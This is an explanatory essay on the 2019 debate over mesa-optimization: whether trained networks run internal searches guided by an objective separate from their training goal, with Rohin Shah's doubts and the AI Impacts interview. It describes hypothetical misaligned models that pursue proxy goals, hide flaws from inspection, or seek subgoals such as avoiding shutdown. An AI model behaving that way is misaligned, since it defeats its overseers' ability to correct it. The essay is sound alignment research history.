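# Early doubts that trained neural networks search for plans that serve a separate objective

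## What the 2019 definition of a learned optimizer assumes

Mesa-optimization is a hypothesized outcome of machine learning in which the training process, itself a search for a good model, produces a model that runs a search of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk, Mikulik, Skalse and Garrabrant (2019) coined the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They explained that such a model could be dangerous because the goal that guides its search might differ from the goal its designers trained for. They had no dangerous example and called their work speculative, and they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of June 2019. Over the next eighteen months, several of their colleagues came to doubt that trained networks would work this way. Much of that disagreement depends on what the definition requires, and understanding the definition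 requires knowing how training works.

### What training selects

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns an input, such as a picture or a position in a game, into an output, such as a label or a move. Programmers choose the general shape of the calculation and a measure of success, either a loss to keep low or a reward to keep high. An automatic procedure, usually gradient descent, then sets the parameters. Gradient descent runs the network on examples, works out how the loss would change if each parameter were slightly larger or smaller, shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Hubinger and colleagues call this procedure the *base optimizer* and the loss or reward the *base objective*.

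The loss depends on what the network outputs and, for the most part, not on how it computes those outputs. A handful of simple rules is enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, as Hubinger and colleagues point out. The Alignment Newsletter, edited by Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, used the same game to introduce their paper in June 2019. In its example, someone searching over programs might first find rules of thumb, such as taking the centre square, and later find minimax, an algorithm that looks ahead through moves and replies and picks the best move. Neither a complete set of rules nor a minimax program ever loses, so counting losses can't show which of the two the training process has found.

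Training puts some direct pressure on a network's internal structure. For example, designers often penalize large parameters, though Hubinger and colleagues describe such pressure as very coarse. Training methods also have *inductive biases*, tendencies to arrive at some solutions more readily than others that fit the data equally well. So the algorithm inside a trained network can't be determined from its training score.

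### The parts of the definition

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". This definition sets four conditions, and a system can meet some without meeting the others.

- **There is a space of candidates.** While the system runs, it has alternatives to work on: possible outputs, plans, policies or strategies.
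- **The system searches the space.** It examines candidates and selects among them. Choosing that happened earlier, in a designer's head or during training, does not count.
- **A score guides the search.** Candidates win or lose by how well they do on some criterion.
- **The system represents the score explicitly.** The criterion exists somewhere inside as a thing that the search consults, and is more than a pattern that an observer could read into the results.

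A household thermostat has an explicit objective, a target temperature that anyone can read and change, but it never compares plans. Another program might compare a few plans, yet its tendency towards some result might come mostly from the process that proposes them. The scoring step would then contain only a small part of what one would want to call the program's goal. The definition does not specify how many candidates a system must compare to count as searching, or how tidy a representation must be to count as explicit.

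A trained model that meets the definition is a *mesa-optimizer*, and the score that guides its search is its *mesa-objective*. *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", to indicate an optimizer one level below the training process. It applies the term to the whole trained network, considered as an algorithm, rather than to a small agent inside it. Most trained models need not be mesa-optimizers. An image classifier, for example, is produced by optimization but does not generally perform any.

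Under the simplifying assumption that a mesa-optimizer finds the best policy by its own lights, Hubinger and colleagues write the relation between the two objectives as follows:

θ\* = argmax over θ of E[ O_base(π_θ) ], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[ O_mesa(π | θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, π for a policy (a rule that assigns an action to each situation) and E for an average over the situations that arise. The right-hand part describes the network, which follows the policy that does best on its mesa-objective. The left-hand part describes training, which picks the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective. The mesa-objective does not appear in the left-hand part and affects training only through the policy it produces, so training can select any mesa-objective that yields good behaviour on the training data.

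*Inner alignment* is the problem of making the model's own objective match the base objective, while *outer alignment* is the problem of choosing a base objective that captures what the designers want. *Risks from Learned Optimization* illustrates inner alignment with evolution, treated as a base optimizer that selects for reproductive fitness. On this account, plants carry out responses that evolution has tuned in advance. Humans also plan, but far more for food, company or comfort than for the spread of their genes, and some decide not to have children. The paper presents the comparison as an evocative analogy that probably would not survive close scrutiny.

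### Why a bottle cap does not qualify

The definition's most contestable choice is that it depends only on a system's mechanism, so two systems could behave identically and only one be an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues defend this choice with the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search. The cap's designer did the searching, by considering possible tools for holding water.

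They took the example from Filan's blog post *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, which credits it to Abram Demski. Filan was criticizing definitions under which a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. He admitted that the cap was a weak counterexample, because it can be described more simply, without goals, as a rigid object of a certain shape. So he added a second example, his liver, which has no simple description. Without a working liver, Filan would be dead and his bank balance much lower, but it still seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance.

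In a later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan raised the opposite objection to the same definitions, that they can wrongly exclude an optimizer. A Frankfurt case is a philosophical thought experiment in which someone does something by choice, but a hidden backup would have made it happen anyway. If an optimizer has such a backup, the result would be the same without the optimizer, so a definition that requires its absence to make a difference excludes it.

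Behavioural definitions also have trouble excluding anything. Hubinger and colleagues observe that every object, even a brick, perfectly maximizes the objective of doing exactly what it does, but knowing this is not useful.

In an interview with Filan on the alignment podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger gave a further reason for defining optimizers by their internals: he wanted to estimate how likely training is to produce one. Behaviour on the training data cannot distinguish a model with an internal objective from a bundle of rules that gives the same results, so which of them training produces depends on inductive biases. Those biases act on the model's internals, so judging whether they favour optimizers requires some account of what an optimizer looks like inside. This seems a good reason to study mechanism. It is a weaker reason to think that explicit search is the mechanism that matters,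 which is the claim most of the later criticism addressed.

Filan had hoped for a definition that someone could check against a program's source code without running it. Reviewing his own post later, he wrote that to his knowledge nobody had produced one. The 2019 definition is a step toward this but does not provide a test. Hubinger and colleagues say it is hard to determine whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer, because no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists and the tools for reading networks are poor.

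### Three ways out of a maze

The distinction is easier to apply to a small example, such as three programs that can each get from a starting point in a maze to the exit.

Three programs navigate a maze. The first carries out a stored list of turns (left, left, straight on, right) in order. The second has a rule to take the rightmost open passage at each junction and turn round at a dead end. The third receives a map of the maze, lists possible routes, scores each one, and follows the route with the highest score. The score rewards reaching the exit and deducts a little for every step.

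| | Stored list | Junction rule | Route search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares candidates while running | No | No | Yes, possible routes |
| What determines the next step | Place in the list | Passages in view | Scores of whole routes |
| Where "reach the exit" appears | Nowhere | Nowhere | In the scoring step |
| Result in an unfamiliar maze | Almost always fails | Often succeeds | Succeeds, given a correct map and enough time |
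| Optimizer by the 2019 definition | No | No | Yes |

Only the route search meets the definition. It uses *explicit search*, which means that it generates candidate plans, scores each one and chooses by the score. The junction rule is a *heuristic*, a rule that picks an action based on the situation without comparing plans. A person wrote this one, but training could produce similar ones, and a large network could contain thousands of heuristics, some of which work where others fail.

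The junction rule gets a walker out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, including mazes that its programmer never saw. It can fail in other mazes, where a walker may circle a free-standing block forever, but it shows that a program can handle new situations without search. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model which stores a separate answer for every input can never be a mesa-optimizer. They also contrast a turn-by-turn solution to one long maze with a general path-finding algorithm, as part of an argument that pressure towards short programs favours search. That contrast leaves out rules that are short, general and free of search, such as the junction rule.

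On AXRP, Hubinger gave a maze example of what can go wrong with a program that does search. The designers train a model on small mazes, each with a green arrow at the end, and reward it for reaching the end. Then they put it in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The model may fail to cope with the larger mazes. It may cope and go to the end, as intended. Or it may cope just as well but go to the arrow, because the objective of reaching the arrow worked as well in training as the objective of reaching the end. The last outcome worried Hubinger and colleagues because the model keeps all its skill and applies it to the wrong objective.

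### The hope of reading out an objective

If the route-searching program had this fault, a programmer could easily fix it by finding the scoring step and changing it to award points for the exit instead of the arrow. The map-reading and route-finding could stay the same. An objective is *separable* when it sits in an identifiable part of the system, where someone could read or replace it without changing the system's abilities.

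A neural network has no labelled lines of code, but interpretability research, which tries to work out what the numbers inside a network represent, might find the equivalent. Hubinger and colleagues wanted methods for telling whether a network is optimizing, what it is optimizing for and what information it takes into account. They also considered inspecting networks' internals during training to choose between them, but judged this out of reach with the tools of 2019. Even with better tools, they thought, the inspection might have to be better at finding problems than the mesa-optimizer was at hiding them.

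Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, later put forward the strongest version of the idea. He proposes finding the network's internal concept for whatever the designers want it to pursue, finding its internal search process, and rewiring the search to aim at that concept. He thinks this would eliminate the inner alignment problem and leave only the choice of target. The proposal assumes that the network has a usable internal concept of the target and contains a search that can be pointed at different targets.

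The junction rule cannot be repaired this way because nothing in it can be pointed elsewhere. A programmer who wanted the walker to stop at the arrow would have to write a different rule. An inspector facing a network of thousands of heuristics would be worse off, because even if each one were legible, the inspector would still have to work out what they would do together in a situation nobody has tried. Wentworth allows that his assumptions may fail, but suggests that a system without this kind of search might not be very dangerous. If he is right, losing the plan matters much less.

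### What the doubters questioned

Shah, Matthew Barnett (who wrote about the subject on the Alignment Forum) and several others raised objections in 2019 and 2020 that bear on three questions.

Hubinger and colleagues had offered reasons to expect trained networks to search in sufficiently varied environments. The main ones were that search adapts to new cases and that a short search program can produce complicated behaviour. The doubters thought a large enough mixture of heuristics might achieve the same results.

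*Are the goals of trained networks separable from their abilities?* They are more likely to be if the networks search, but search doesn't guarantee it. A readable target can also exist without search, as it does in a thermostat. Whether we can read out a network's objective depends mostly on whether its goals are separable from its abilities.

Hubinger and colleagues left open whether the danger depends on search or on a separable goal. In a footnote, they explain that their underlying worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives enough structure for coherent objectives to arise, but add that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. One possible reason to doubt that it is necessary is that a walker with no map or plans could also reach the green arrow by following only a rule to head for anything green in view.

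## June 2019: whether heuristics can match learned search

Hubinger and colleagues expected trained networks to search mainly where their tasks are varied. They reasoned that training can't prepare a separate response for every situation, so beyond some point it gets better results from a network that works out its responses as it goes. They posted this part of their paper on the Alignment Forum at the start of June 2019 as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*. Rohin Shah disagreed in the comments because he thought a large enough bundle of heuristics could reach any level of performance on realistic tasks.

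### Choosing in advance or on the spot

Hubinger and colleagues measure *optimization power*, the amount of selection a task requires, in bits. Each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, so ten bits narrow 1,024 candidates to one. They hypothesize that reaching a given standard of performance in an environment always takes some minimum number of bits.

The unit is hard to apply to a real network. One commenter asked how often gradient descent halves anything. The suggested answer was to take the loss that training reached and work out what share of all possible parameter settings would do at least as well. If one setting in 1,024 would, training has supplied ten bits. This count is best treated as informal, because parameters vary continuously and their possible values have no finite total. The person who suggested the method admitted that it isn't strictly legitimate for this reason.

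However many bits of optimization a task requires, they can come from the base optimizer, which selects a finely tuned network during training, or from the network itself, which selects actions as it runs. In 2019, developers used far more computation to train most models than to run them. Hubinger and colleagues thought that for those models it was generally better to do the optimization during training, which would produce a network of highly tuned heuristics.

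They thought a greater variety of situations would favor search over heuristics. Training fixes a heuristic before the situation is known, so the heuristic must work in every situation that might come up, whereas a search only has to find a good action for the current one. A network that searches can also adapt to a new situation immediately, while training can only correct a heuristic afterwards. They compared this to evolution, which they said had kept plants' responses simple because it had to tune them for a very wide range of circumstances.

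### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula. They suppose that an environment consists of many instances, such as separate mazes, and that each one requires a completely distinct policy. Training has a limited supply of bits to divide between tuning the network's responses and producing a network that can search. The best amount of search is then

x\* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

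- **P** is the optimization power, in bits, that the base optimizer applies over the whole of training. It should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- **N** is the number of instances.
- **x** is the optimization power that the trained network applies in each instance while it runs.
- **f(x)** is the price of search, meaning the bits that the base optimizer must spend to get a network capable of x bits.
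- **x\*** is the value of x that makes the bracketed total largest.

Training uses f(x) of its P bits to produce the searcher and must divide the rest among N instances, so each instance receives (P − f(x))/N bits of tuning. The search term x isn't divided by N, because the network can apply its whole search to each instance. Training can't use more than P bits, and the network's computing power limits x.

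The original has no numbers, but simple ones show how the formula behaves. Let P be 10,000 and let f(x) = x², so that each extra bit of search uses more of P than the one before. Increasing x by a small amount adds that amount to the search term and subtracts 2x/N times that amount from the tuning term. These balance when 2x = N, so the best x is N/2, as long as x² is no more than 10,000.

| Instances (N) | Best x | Price of the searcher | Tuning per instance | Total with search | Total without search |
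|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten instances, search adds 0.25 percent to the total. With 100 instances, it adds 25 percent. At 200, the searcher uses up the entire training budget. Beyond that, the total stays at 100 bits, while the total for tuning alone keeps falling. Hubinger and colleagues say the x term comes to dominate, in the sense that the tuning term shrinks towards zero as N grows. They therefore suggest that developers might make mesa-optimizers less likely by training many specialized systems on narrow tasks instead of one general system.

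### Distinct policies and a fixed price

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. The argument depends mostly on two of these simplifications, that every instance needs its own policy and that the difficulty of producing a searcher hardly depends on the environment.

If instances can share a policy, training doesn't have to divide its tuning among N instances. The junction rule from the maze example solves an unlimited number of mazes, so the effective N for those mazes is one. A commenter made a similar point about language models. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned only to predict the next piece of text, yet it did well on many tasks with that one policy. The commenter tentatively suggested that in such cases more tasks make investing in training more worthwhile, the reverse of what the formula implies.

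In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues concede that N is vague. It is unclear, for example, whether N is larger for an environment whose broad features stay the same while its details vary at random, or for one that contains two broad categories of similar instances. They suggest holding variety constant at every level except one and seeing what happens as that one changes. This preserves the claim that search becomes more worthwhile as N grows, but it gives no way to determine N for chess or for driving a car. A thousand situations that fall into ten kinds might have an N of ten, and in the example above search was barely worthwhile at ten.

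Shah objected to the formula's use of the same f(x) for every N. Hubinger and colleagues had justified this by describing optimization as a general algorithm that looks the same wherever one applies it. Shah thought this "blatantly false" unless the only optimizers are things like AIXI, a theoretical agent that assumes almost nothing about its environment and would need unlimited computation. He pointed out that humans wouldn't count as optimizers by that standard. A searcher with a realistic amount of computation needs knowledge of its domain, or it will repeat work that training has already done.

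He took his examples from computer science. The satisfiability problem is to find settings of true-or-false variables that meet every condition on a list. No known method is fast in general, but a fast one exists when each condition involves at most two variables. Finding the longest path through a network is also hard in general, but it is easy when no path can loop back on itself. Both fast methods exploit a structure that only some problems have.

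How much this weakens the model depends on how much knowledge a searcher can reuse. If it could reuse none, training would have to equip it separately for every instance, which would take N times x² bits. The N then cancels out, and the best x stays at half a bit whether there are ten instances or 100. Search would add only a quarter of a bit to the total in either case, compared with 25 bits for 100 instances in the table, so variety would no longer favour search.

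Hubinger agreed that the difficulty of obtaining optimization would vary, and the footnote now describes it as only "relatively independent" of the environment. But he suspected that environments differ more in how much optimization they require than in how hard it is to obtain. Shah replied that he had quite a strong intuition to the contrary, and neither pursued the disagreement. I know of no way to settle this from first principles, but the examples support Shah's claim that efficient search is specialized. They don't show how far the same knowledge might help across many instances, as knowledge of chess helps in every chess position.

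The example also favors search because the bits needed for it rise smoothly from zero, so training can add a tiny amount of search using almost none. Hubinger and colleagues warn that gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it helps at all. Suppose that any searcher needs 1,000 bits before it does anything useful. With ten instances, the best searcher would then lower the total from 1,000 to 902.5, so training would do better without one. With 100 instances, it would still raise the total from 100 to 115. Search starts to raise the total at about 63 instances.

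Hubinger and colleagues describe another route to search that doesn't depend on N. Humans often act as optimizers, so a network that predicts humans may have to reason about optimization, and it could reuse the same machinery to optimize for itself. One commenter questioned that last step, since being able to reason about photosynthesis doesn't enable a system to photosynthesize. Even the machinery for reasoning about arithmetic, the commenter argued, is probably different from the machinery for doing a particular sum. The commenter allowed that optimization might be a special case because it is so generic.

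### Chess without a built-in search

Hubinger and colleagues thought tuned heuristics were not enough for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Their example of a successful program was one like DeepMind's AlphaZero, which combines a trained network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network supplies heuristics that guide the search through possible lines of play from the current position. Programmers wrote the search by hand, so AlphaZero as a whole searches without having learned to.

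Shah criticized a claim about deep Q-networks (DQNs), which have no such help and directly estimate how good each available action is. Hubinger and colleagues argued that if someone could train an ordinary DQN to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally, which would make it a mesa-optimizer.

Shah first pointed out that, with unlimited time and space, a DQN could become a lookup table containing the best move for every position. Hubinger added a footnote restricting the claim to reasonable computational constraints. Shah also disagreed with the spirit of the claim. Given enough capacity and training time, "say, all of the computing resources in the world today", he expected one could get a very large bundle of learned heuristics that plays chess well.

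He thought AlphaZero's network might already be such a bundle. He was fairly sure that it would play very well without the tree search, and he was willing to bet that a larger network with more computation would keep improving. He had spent two minutes looking for figures and found none. Hubinger believed that the network alone was very good but not superhuman, at about the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster.

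That estimate doesn't decide the question, because nobody in the exchange knew how the network chose its moves. Hubinger suspected it already did some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program. AlphaZero is also an awkward test case because its programmers built in a search, and Hubinger and colleagues note elsewhere in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* that a built-in search may reduce the benefit of learning another one.

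Hubinger's broader answer was that this is a matter of degree. In a sufficiently varied environment, heuristics alone do pretty well, some optimization does better, and more does better still. The remaining questions are how good play must be to count as playing well, and how much internal lookahead counts as something like a tree search. A later post, *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, takes a similar view, using the example of a grandmaster who has one second per move. The grandmaster probably relies on heuristics, but years of play have shaped them, often through explicit searches made with more time.

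Shah did not accept that the disagreement was about thresholds. He maintained that heuristics are enough for any level of performance, even if adding a hand-written search would improve the result further. He suspected that if AlphaZero's network turned out to do something like a tree search, a larger network trained in the same way would not. This is the most testable claim in the exchange. Hubinger instead expected that a network would need more internal search to play at the level of the full program.

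The toy model partly supports both views. Keep N at 100 and raise P from 10,000 to 1,000,000, as if training had a hundred times the resources. Tuning then supplies 9,975 bits per instance instead of 75, and search's share of the total falls from 40 percent to about half of one percent. So in any fixed environment, search contributes little after enough training, much as Shah thought. But the best x is still 50, because that much search is still worthwhile. Shah himself expected the best chess program at any given level of computation to be a network with a small search added on top. If search helps at every scale, training puts some pressure on networks to learn it when programmers leave it out, although gradient descent may be unable to find it.

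### What a search has to know

Shah also questioned whether a learned search would generalize to new situations as well as Hubinger and colleagues assumed. He argued that search generalizes well only if the searcher can accurately determine its options, their consequences and how good those consequences would be. He found it "extremely unclear" that a mesa-optimizer could do all of this well enough.

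If someone has built a wall in the maze since the map was drawn, the route search may plan a path through it. The junction rule depends only on which passages are open, so the map's error doesn't affect it. A more powerful search wouldn't help, because it would still use the outdated map.

AlphaZero avoids the problem because its programmers gave it the rules of the game. It can compute every legal move, the exact position each move produces, and who has won at the end. Shah thought this was why its search generalizes correctly, and he was unsure what would happen if it had to learn the rules as well. He compared it with OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play Dota 2 and StarCraft II, video games in which a program does not start with a perfect simulator. Their developers did not use AlphaZero's method, and Shah took the results as cases in which the base optimizer did most of the optimization.

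He added that the two networks might contain mesa-optimizers that nobody could see. This makes the comparison much weaker, because OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are evidence that a program can play a complicated game well without a hand-written tree search, but they don't rule out a search that developed during training.

The argument about accuracy is stronger because it applies where search was supposed to have the advantage. Hubinger and colleagues favoured search for situations that training had not covered, where a network's predictions of consequences are most likely to be wrong. Their formula counts every bit of search at full value. If errors made each bit worth half as much, search would add 6.25 bits in the example with 100 instances, instead of 25. Heuristics also go wrong in unfamiliar situations, so the case for search depends on learned predictions being more reliable there than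 learned responses. The exchange contained no evidence on whether they are.

### A game made to defeat heuristics

One commenter thought Shah's claim was false for at least some tasks and described a game to show it. The game uses SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any text into a string of 256 bits. The same text always gives the same bits, but changing one letter gives a completely different string, and no one knows a way to predict the result without computing it.

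Two players start with an empty string and take turns adding either A or B to the end. After each turn, the game replaces the whole string with its SHA-256 output. Player 1 wins if the first bit is 1 after ten turns; otherwise player 2 wins. A chess player can learn that certain positions tend to be good, but here a string's appearance doesn't show who is ahead. To choose well, a player has to compute where each letter leads, then where each reply leads, and so on to the end. The game can go only 1,024 ways, so a computer can easily check them all.

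The fixed starting point weakens the example. If player 1 moves first, a table with 31 entries covers every position that can arise under a chosen strategy, and a trained network could store it. The commenter's alternative version avoids this problem by having a single player start from a random string, since there are far too many starting strings to memorize.

In the single-player version, guessing wins about half the time. A player who guesses until the last turn and then computes the result of each letter wins about three times in four. Looking just two turns ahead at the end is still explicit search, and it wins about 15 times in 16 because it gives the player four results to choose from.

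Shah agreed that the game was an exception and said he had meant his claim to cover "realistic" tasks, which he didn't yet know how to define. Later he became less sure that he should have conceded this. He noted that a network could memorize the whole table in the limit, and said he wouldn't be surprised if it achieved some accuracy without doing so. The second claim seems doubtful for the random version, because if SHA-256 works as intended, a network that hasn't memorized the answers can beat chance only by computing the function.

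The game is stronger evidence against heuristics than for learned search. A network would have to learn SHA-256 from wins and losses alone. A half-correct version of the function is no better than a guess, so gradient descent would have no gradual improvement to follow. Training on this game would most likely produce a network that plays at chance.

Shah limited his claim to realistic tasks but did not define "realistic", which makes the claim hard to test because he could dismiss any counterexample as unrealistic. One natural reading is that in a realistic task, similar situations mostly call for similar actions. This is not at all true of the SHA-256 game and only partly true of chess, where moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning position into a losing one. That partial fit may be why both sides found chess a useful example.

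### Whether learning is itself a search

A commenter then gave machine learning as an example of a realistic task that seems hard to do without search. Shah replied that humans learn reasonably well, and so do systems produced by meta-learning, in which developers train a network on many learning problems so that it can learn new ones. He thought that neither humans nor these systems do search, although this depended on how loosely one used the word.

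The commenter had watched a child play logic puzzles. With a new game, the child had to try moves, get stuck and backtrack, much as a tree search does. The child then built up intuition and recognized solutions earlier and earlier, sometimes at first sight. When the puzzles became harder or changed in character, the child returned to trial and error. Shah agreed that simulating possible moves looks like search when one knows the rules, but he answered that one usually doesn't have a good model of the system and needs something else.

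In the puzzle example, the child searches when intuition is missing, and the results of searching become intuition. A network that worked this way could look like a bundle of heuristics on familiar problems and like a searcher on new ones, so testing it only on familiar problems would wrongly suggest that it never searches.

Part of the disagreement was about the meaning of "search". Shah did not count standard learning algorithms as search, even though they have a clearly delineated objective and are not just bags of heuristics. He was thinking of gradient descent, which follows a slope instead of trying out alternatives. The commenter objected that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, must involve search when the system explores. Shah accepted this for cases where rewards are rare, but he doubted that such training would get very far. He thought learning from frequent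 rewards or demonstrations is more like following instructions.

Hubinger and colleagues treat gradient descent as a standard example of an optimizer, so a network that ran something like it internally could be a mesa-optimizer by their definition even if it did no search by Shah's. Shah granted that learning algorithms fit the mesa-optimization story well enough, because they have a distinct objective. When the commenter asked what larger issue depended on this, Shah focused more on objectives than on search. He answered that a broadly capable network might have no single goal that one could separate from its abilities.

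## Summer 2019: whether a network's goal can be separated from its abilities

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had written about AI risk for many years, asked Shah in a comment what depended on their dispute. Shah thought training on real tasks could plausibly produce something like a mesa-optimizer, with broad abilities it could use in domains where it had little experience. But he doubted that it would consist of "two clean parts (mesa objective + capabilities)". If it didn't, there would be no single objective that it was obviously optimizing for in new situations. Shah wasn't sure what would happen then, but he thought this undercut Hubinger and colleagues' account.

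Hubinger and colleagues' main prediction was that a mesa-optimizer would keep pursuing its mesa-objective in unfamiliar situations, like the maze-solver that heads for the green arrow. That prediction depends on the objective, because if no single part of the network determines what counts as success, knowing that the network searches isn't enough to predict where it will go.

### A search with no separate goal

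A system can search without having a separable goal, as a fourth maze program does. Training gave this program three parts. One proposes ten routes, one estimates the length of each, and one scores them, with points for reaching the exit and a small deduction for each estimated step. The program follows the route with the highest score, so it is an optimizer by the 2019 definition.

In training, every exit had a green arrow beside it. The proposing part learned to list routes that end at something green, which worked as well as listing routes that end at the exit. The estimating part learned to overstate the length of narrow passages, which never led to the exit in the training mazes. Neither tendency reduced the program's reward.

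In a larger maze with the arrow in the middle, all ten proposals may end at the arrow. None earns points for reaching the exit, so the program picks the shortest and walks to the arrow. In a maze with nothing green in it, the proposals are more varied and the program may well find the exit. If the exit lies down a narrow passage, the program may take a long detour. An inspector who examined the scoring part would find exactly the objective that the designers wanted, and nothing there to correct.

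One could describe this program as having the right goal but a poor ability to propose routes, or as having several goals in different parts. Nothing in the program favours either description. This hardly matters when a program has three labelled parts, because a programmer can check them all. In a large network, what training has instilled could affect what the network detects, which plans it generates, which consequences it predicts and how it scores them.

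### Why Shah still expected learned optimizers

Shah welcomed the paper in issue 58 of the Alignment Newsletter (24 June 2019) and wrote that a misaligned mesa-optimizer was the existential risk that worried him most at the time. He thought it was unclear whether mesa-optimizers would arise in practice, but quite likely that they would if anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities.

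Shah's reason was that gradient descent is a relatively weak optimizer. It needs a very large number of examples, while people can often learn a new task from a few. An AGI would have to be a much more powerful optimizer, so he expected that gradient descent could produce one only by producing a network that did its own optimizing. He compared this with evolution, which is also slow but produced humans, who learn quickly.

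He thought the systems of 2019 were probably too weak to contain a mesa-optimizer. Like Hubinger and colleagues, he added that if a system did contain one, researchers might be unable to tell.

The same issue summarized a post by Abram Demski that distinguishes selection, in which a system evaluates many options and picks one, from control, in which it can't try the options separately. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't test every path to its target, so it keeps correcting its course. Shah thought most of what people call intelligence was closer to control, which helps explain how he could doubt that networks search and still expect learned optimizers.

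Shah also concluded from the paper that anything that makes training more likely to produce heuristics makes a mesa-optimizer less likely. But if a mesa-optimizer arises anyway, the same pressure makes it more likely to have learned a proxy, such as the arrow, instead of the intended objective. Here Shah treats the heuristics and the objective as different things that training might produce. On Shah's other view, any goal the system had would consist partly of its heuristics.

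### The conversation with AI Impacts

Shah explained that view at more length in *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), published by AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop and what effects it might have. The conversation took place on 6 August 2019, about two months after the paper came out, and AI Impacts published it on 31 October.

Shah said that most of the classic arguments for AI risk imagine a general intelligence that can optimize any objective, and then suppose that someone gives it the wrong one. He didn't think networks trained by reinforcement learning worked like this. In his view, they carry out heuristics that gradient descent has given them and that tended to go with high reward, rather than working out what would bring the most reward and then doing it. He borrowed a comparison from evolutionary psychology, in which organisms execute adaptations instead of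 maximizing fitness. People still act on a taste for sugar that helped their ancestors survive, even where chocolate is cheap and plentiful.

He mostly expected this to continue. If developers built AGI in the next decade or two with something like current techniques, he thought it would be a mesa-optimizer containing a "mishmash" of heuristics. These would point in a particular direction, but nobody could divide them into objectives and intelligence. He thought the same was true of humans.

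Shah put the chance that such an AGI would be a mesa-optimizer at 60 to 70 percent, then settled on "maybe 70%". The estimate assumes that AGI arrives within two decades and comes from essentially current techniques. He meant deep learning with gradient descent or something like it, perhaps with reinforcement learning and meta-learning, and much more computation. Without those techniques, he said, anything could happen, though he might still hold the claim with much less confidence.

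The overall probability depends heavily on these conditions. In the transcript, Shah seems to give a 30 to 40 percent chance that AGI arrives both within two decades and through current techniques, which would make the chance of a mesa-optimizer by this route 21 to 28 percent. The AI Impacts summary can be read as giving a 50 percent chance of AGI within two decades and, if so, a 30 to 40 percent chance that it comes from current techniques, which would make the result 10.5 to 14 percent. Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, pointed out that Shah's account assumed enough computing power would become available. Shah replied that he had no good reasons for believing this and perhaps ought to lower his estimates a bit.

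He described developers training a system on a very wide range of tasks until it contains its own way of learning. The system could then learn from experience as people do, and developers might even turn gradient descent off. He told the interviewers he was going further than he thought the paper did by claiming that, for many tasks, gradient descent is so slow and simple that its best way to succeed is to find a mesa-optimizer. So his 70 percent was mainly an estimate that AGI would involve learned learning, and he gave it while predicting that the result would have no separate objective.

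### What this implies about risk

Robert Long, another of the interviewers, asked why a mishmash would be safer. Shah answered that he didn't know that it would be, but the idea made him less confident in the existing arguments for danger. He especially doubted the arguments about *convergent instrumental subgoals*, which are aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding being switched off, that would help with almost any final goal. The usual argument is that a system with a fixed objective would pursue these subgoals whatever the objective was. Shah thought that humans pursue them only to some extent, and that people can persuade each other to want different things.

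This weakens an argument for danger but isn't much of an argument for safety. Sara Haxhia, who was also interviewing Shah, objected that a human with a lot of power could be dangerous without maximizing anything. Shah agreed and said his view was not an argument for complete safety. A mesa-optimizer's abilities might still carry over to new situations when its objective did not. He also thought humans could gradually lose control to AI systems that ran more and more of the economy, which didn't depend on a clean division either.

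Shah also didn't think that a mishmash of heuristics would be less capable. A commenter on the conversation inferred that such a system probably couldn't plan far ahead, so it would be bad at misleading people for long. Shah disagreed, saying he expected powerful systems to make very long-term plans even if they consisted of heuristics, and pointed out that he could do so himself.

Shah guessed, very roughly, that there was a 90 percent chance that AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most concerned about the long-term future. AI Impacts lists the reasons for his general optimism by weight, and the doubt about separable objectives comes last, after gradual progress that lets researchers correct mistakes and the prospect that AI systems will become easier to understand.

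About five months later, in issue 80 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah wrote that he still broadly agreed with what he had said. He expected heuristics to become increasingly general without dividing naturally into an objective function, a world model and search. This went a little further than his comment to Dai, because he was now also denying that search would be a distinct part. He added that he had not emphasized enough that most of his optimism came from other sources, mainly his expectation of warning signs that AI researchers would not ignore and his view that the arguments for risk were not watertight.

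### Dai's questions

Dai asked Shah for an example of a capable system whose goal can't be cleanly separated from its abilities. Shah offered humans, who don't seem to optimize for one objective. Most people don't think about what their goals are, and even those who think hard about it tend to be unsure. He described someone who wants a family, then decides to devote their life to public service because it is more fulfilling.

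Dai then asked whether a mixed system would be significantly more efficient than a divided one. If it wasn't, and a divided system was safer, he suggested that developers could use inner alignment techniques, such as inspecting and verifying the network, to force a clean division. Shah suspected that mixed systems would be more efficient, mostly because humans and animals seem to be mixed, but he wasn't sure. He also thought it quite plausible that people would build AI in a more interpretable way than evolution built brains, which would make a clean division more likely. He didn't know whether the division would make a system safer.

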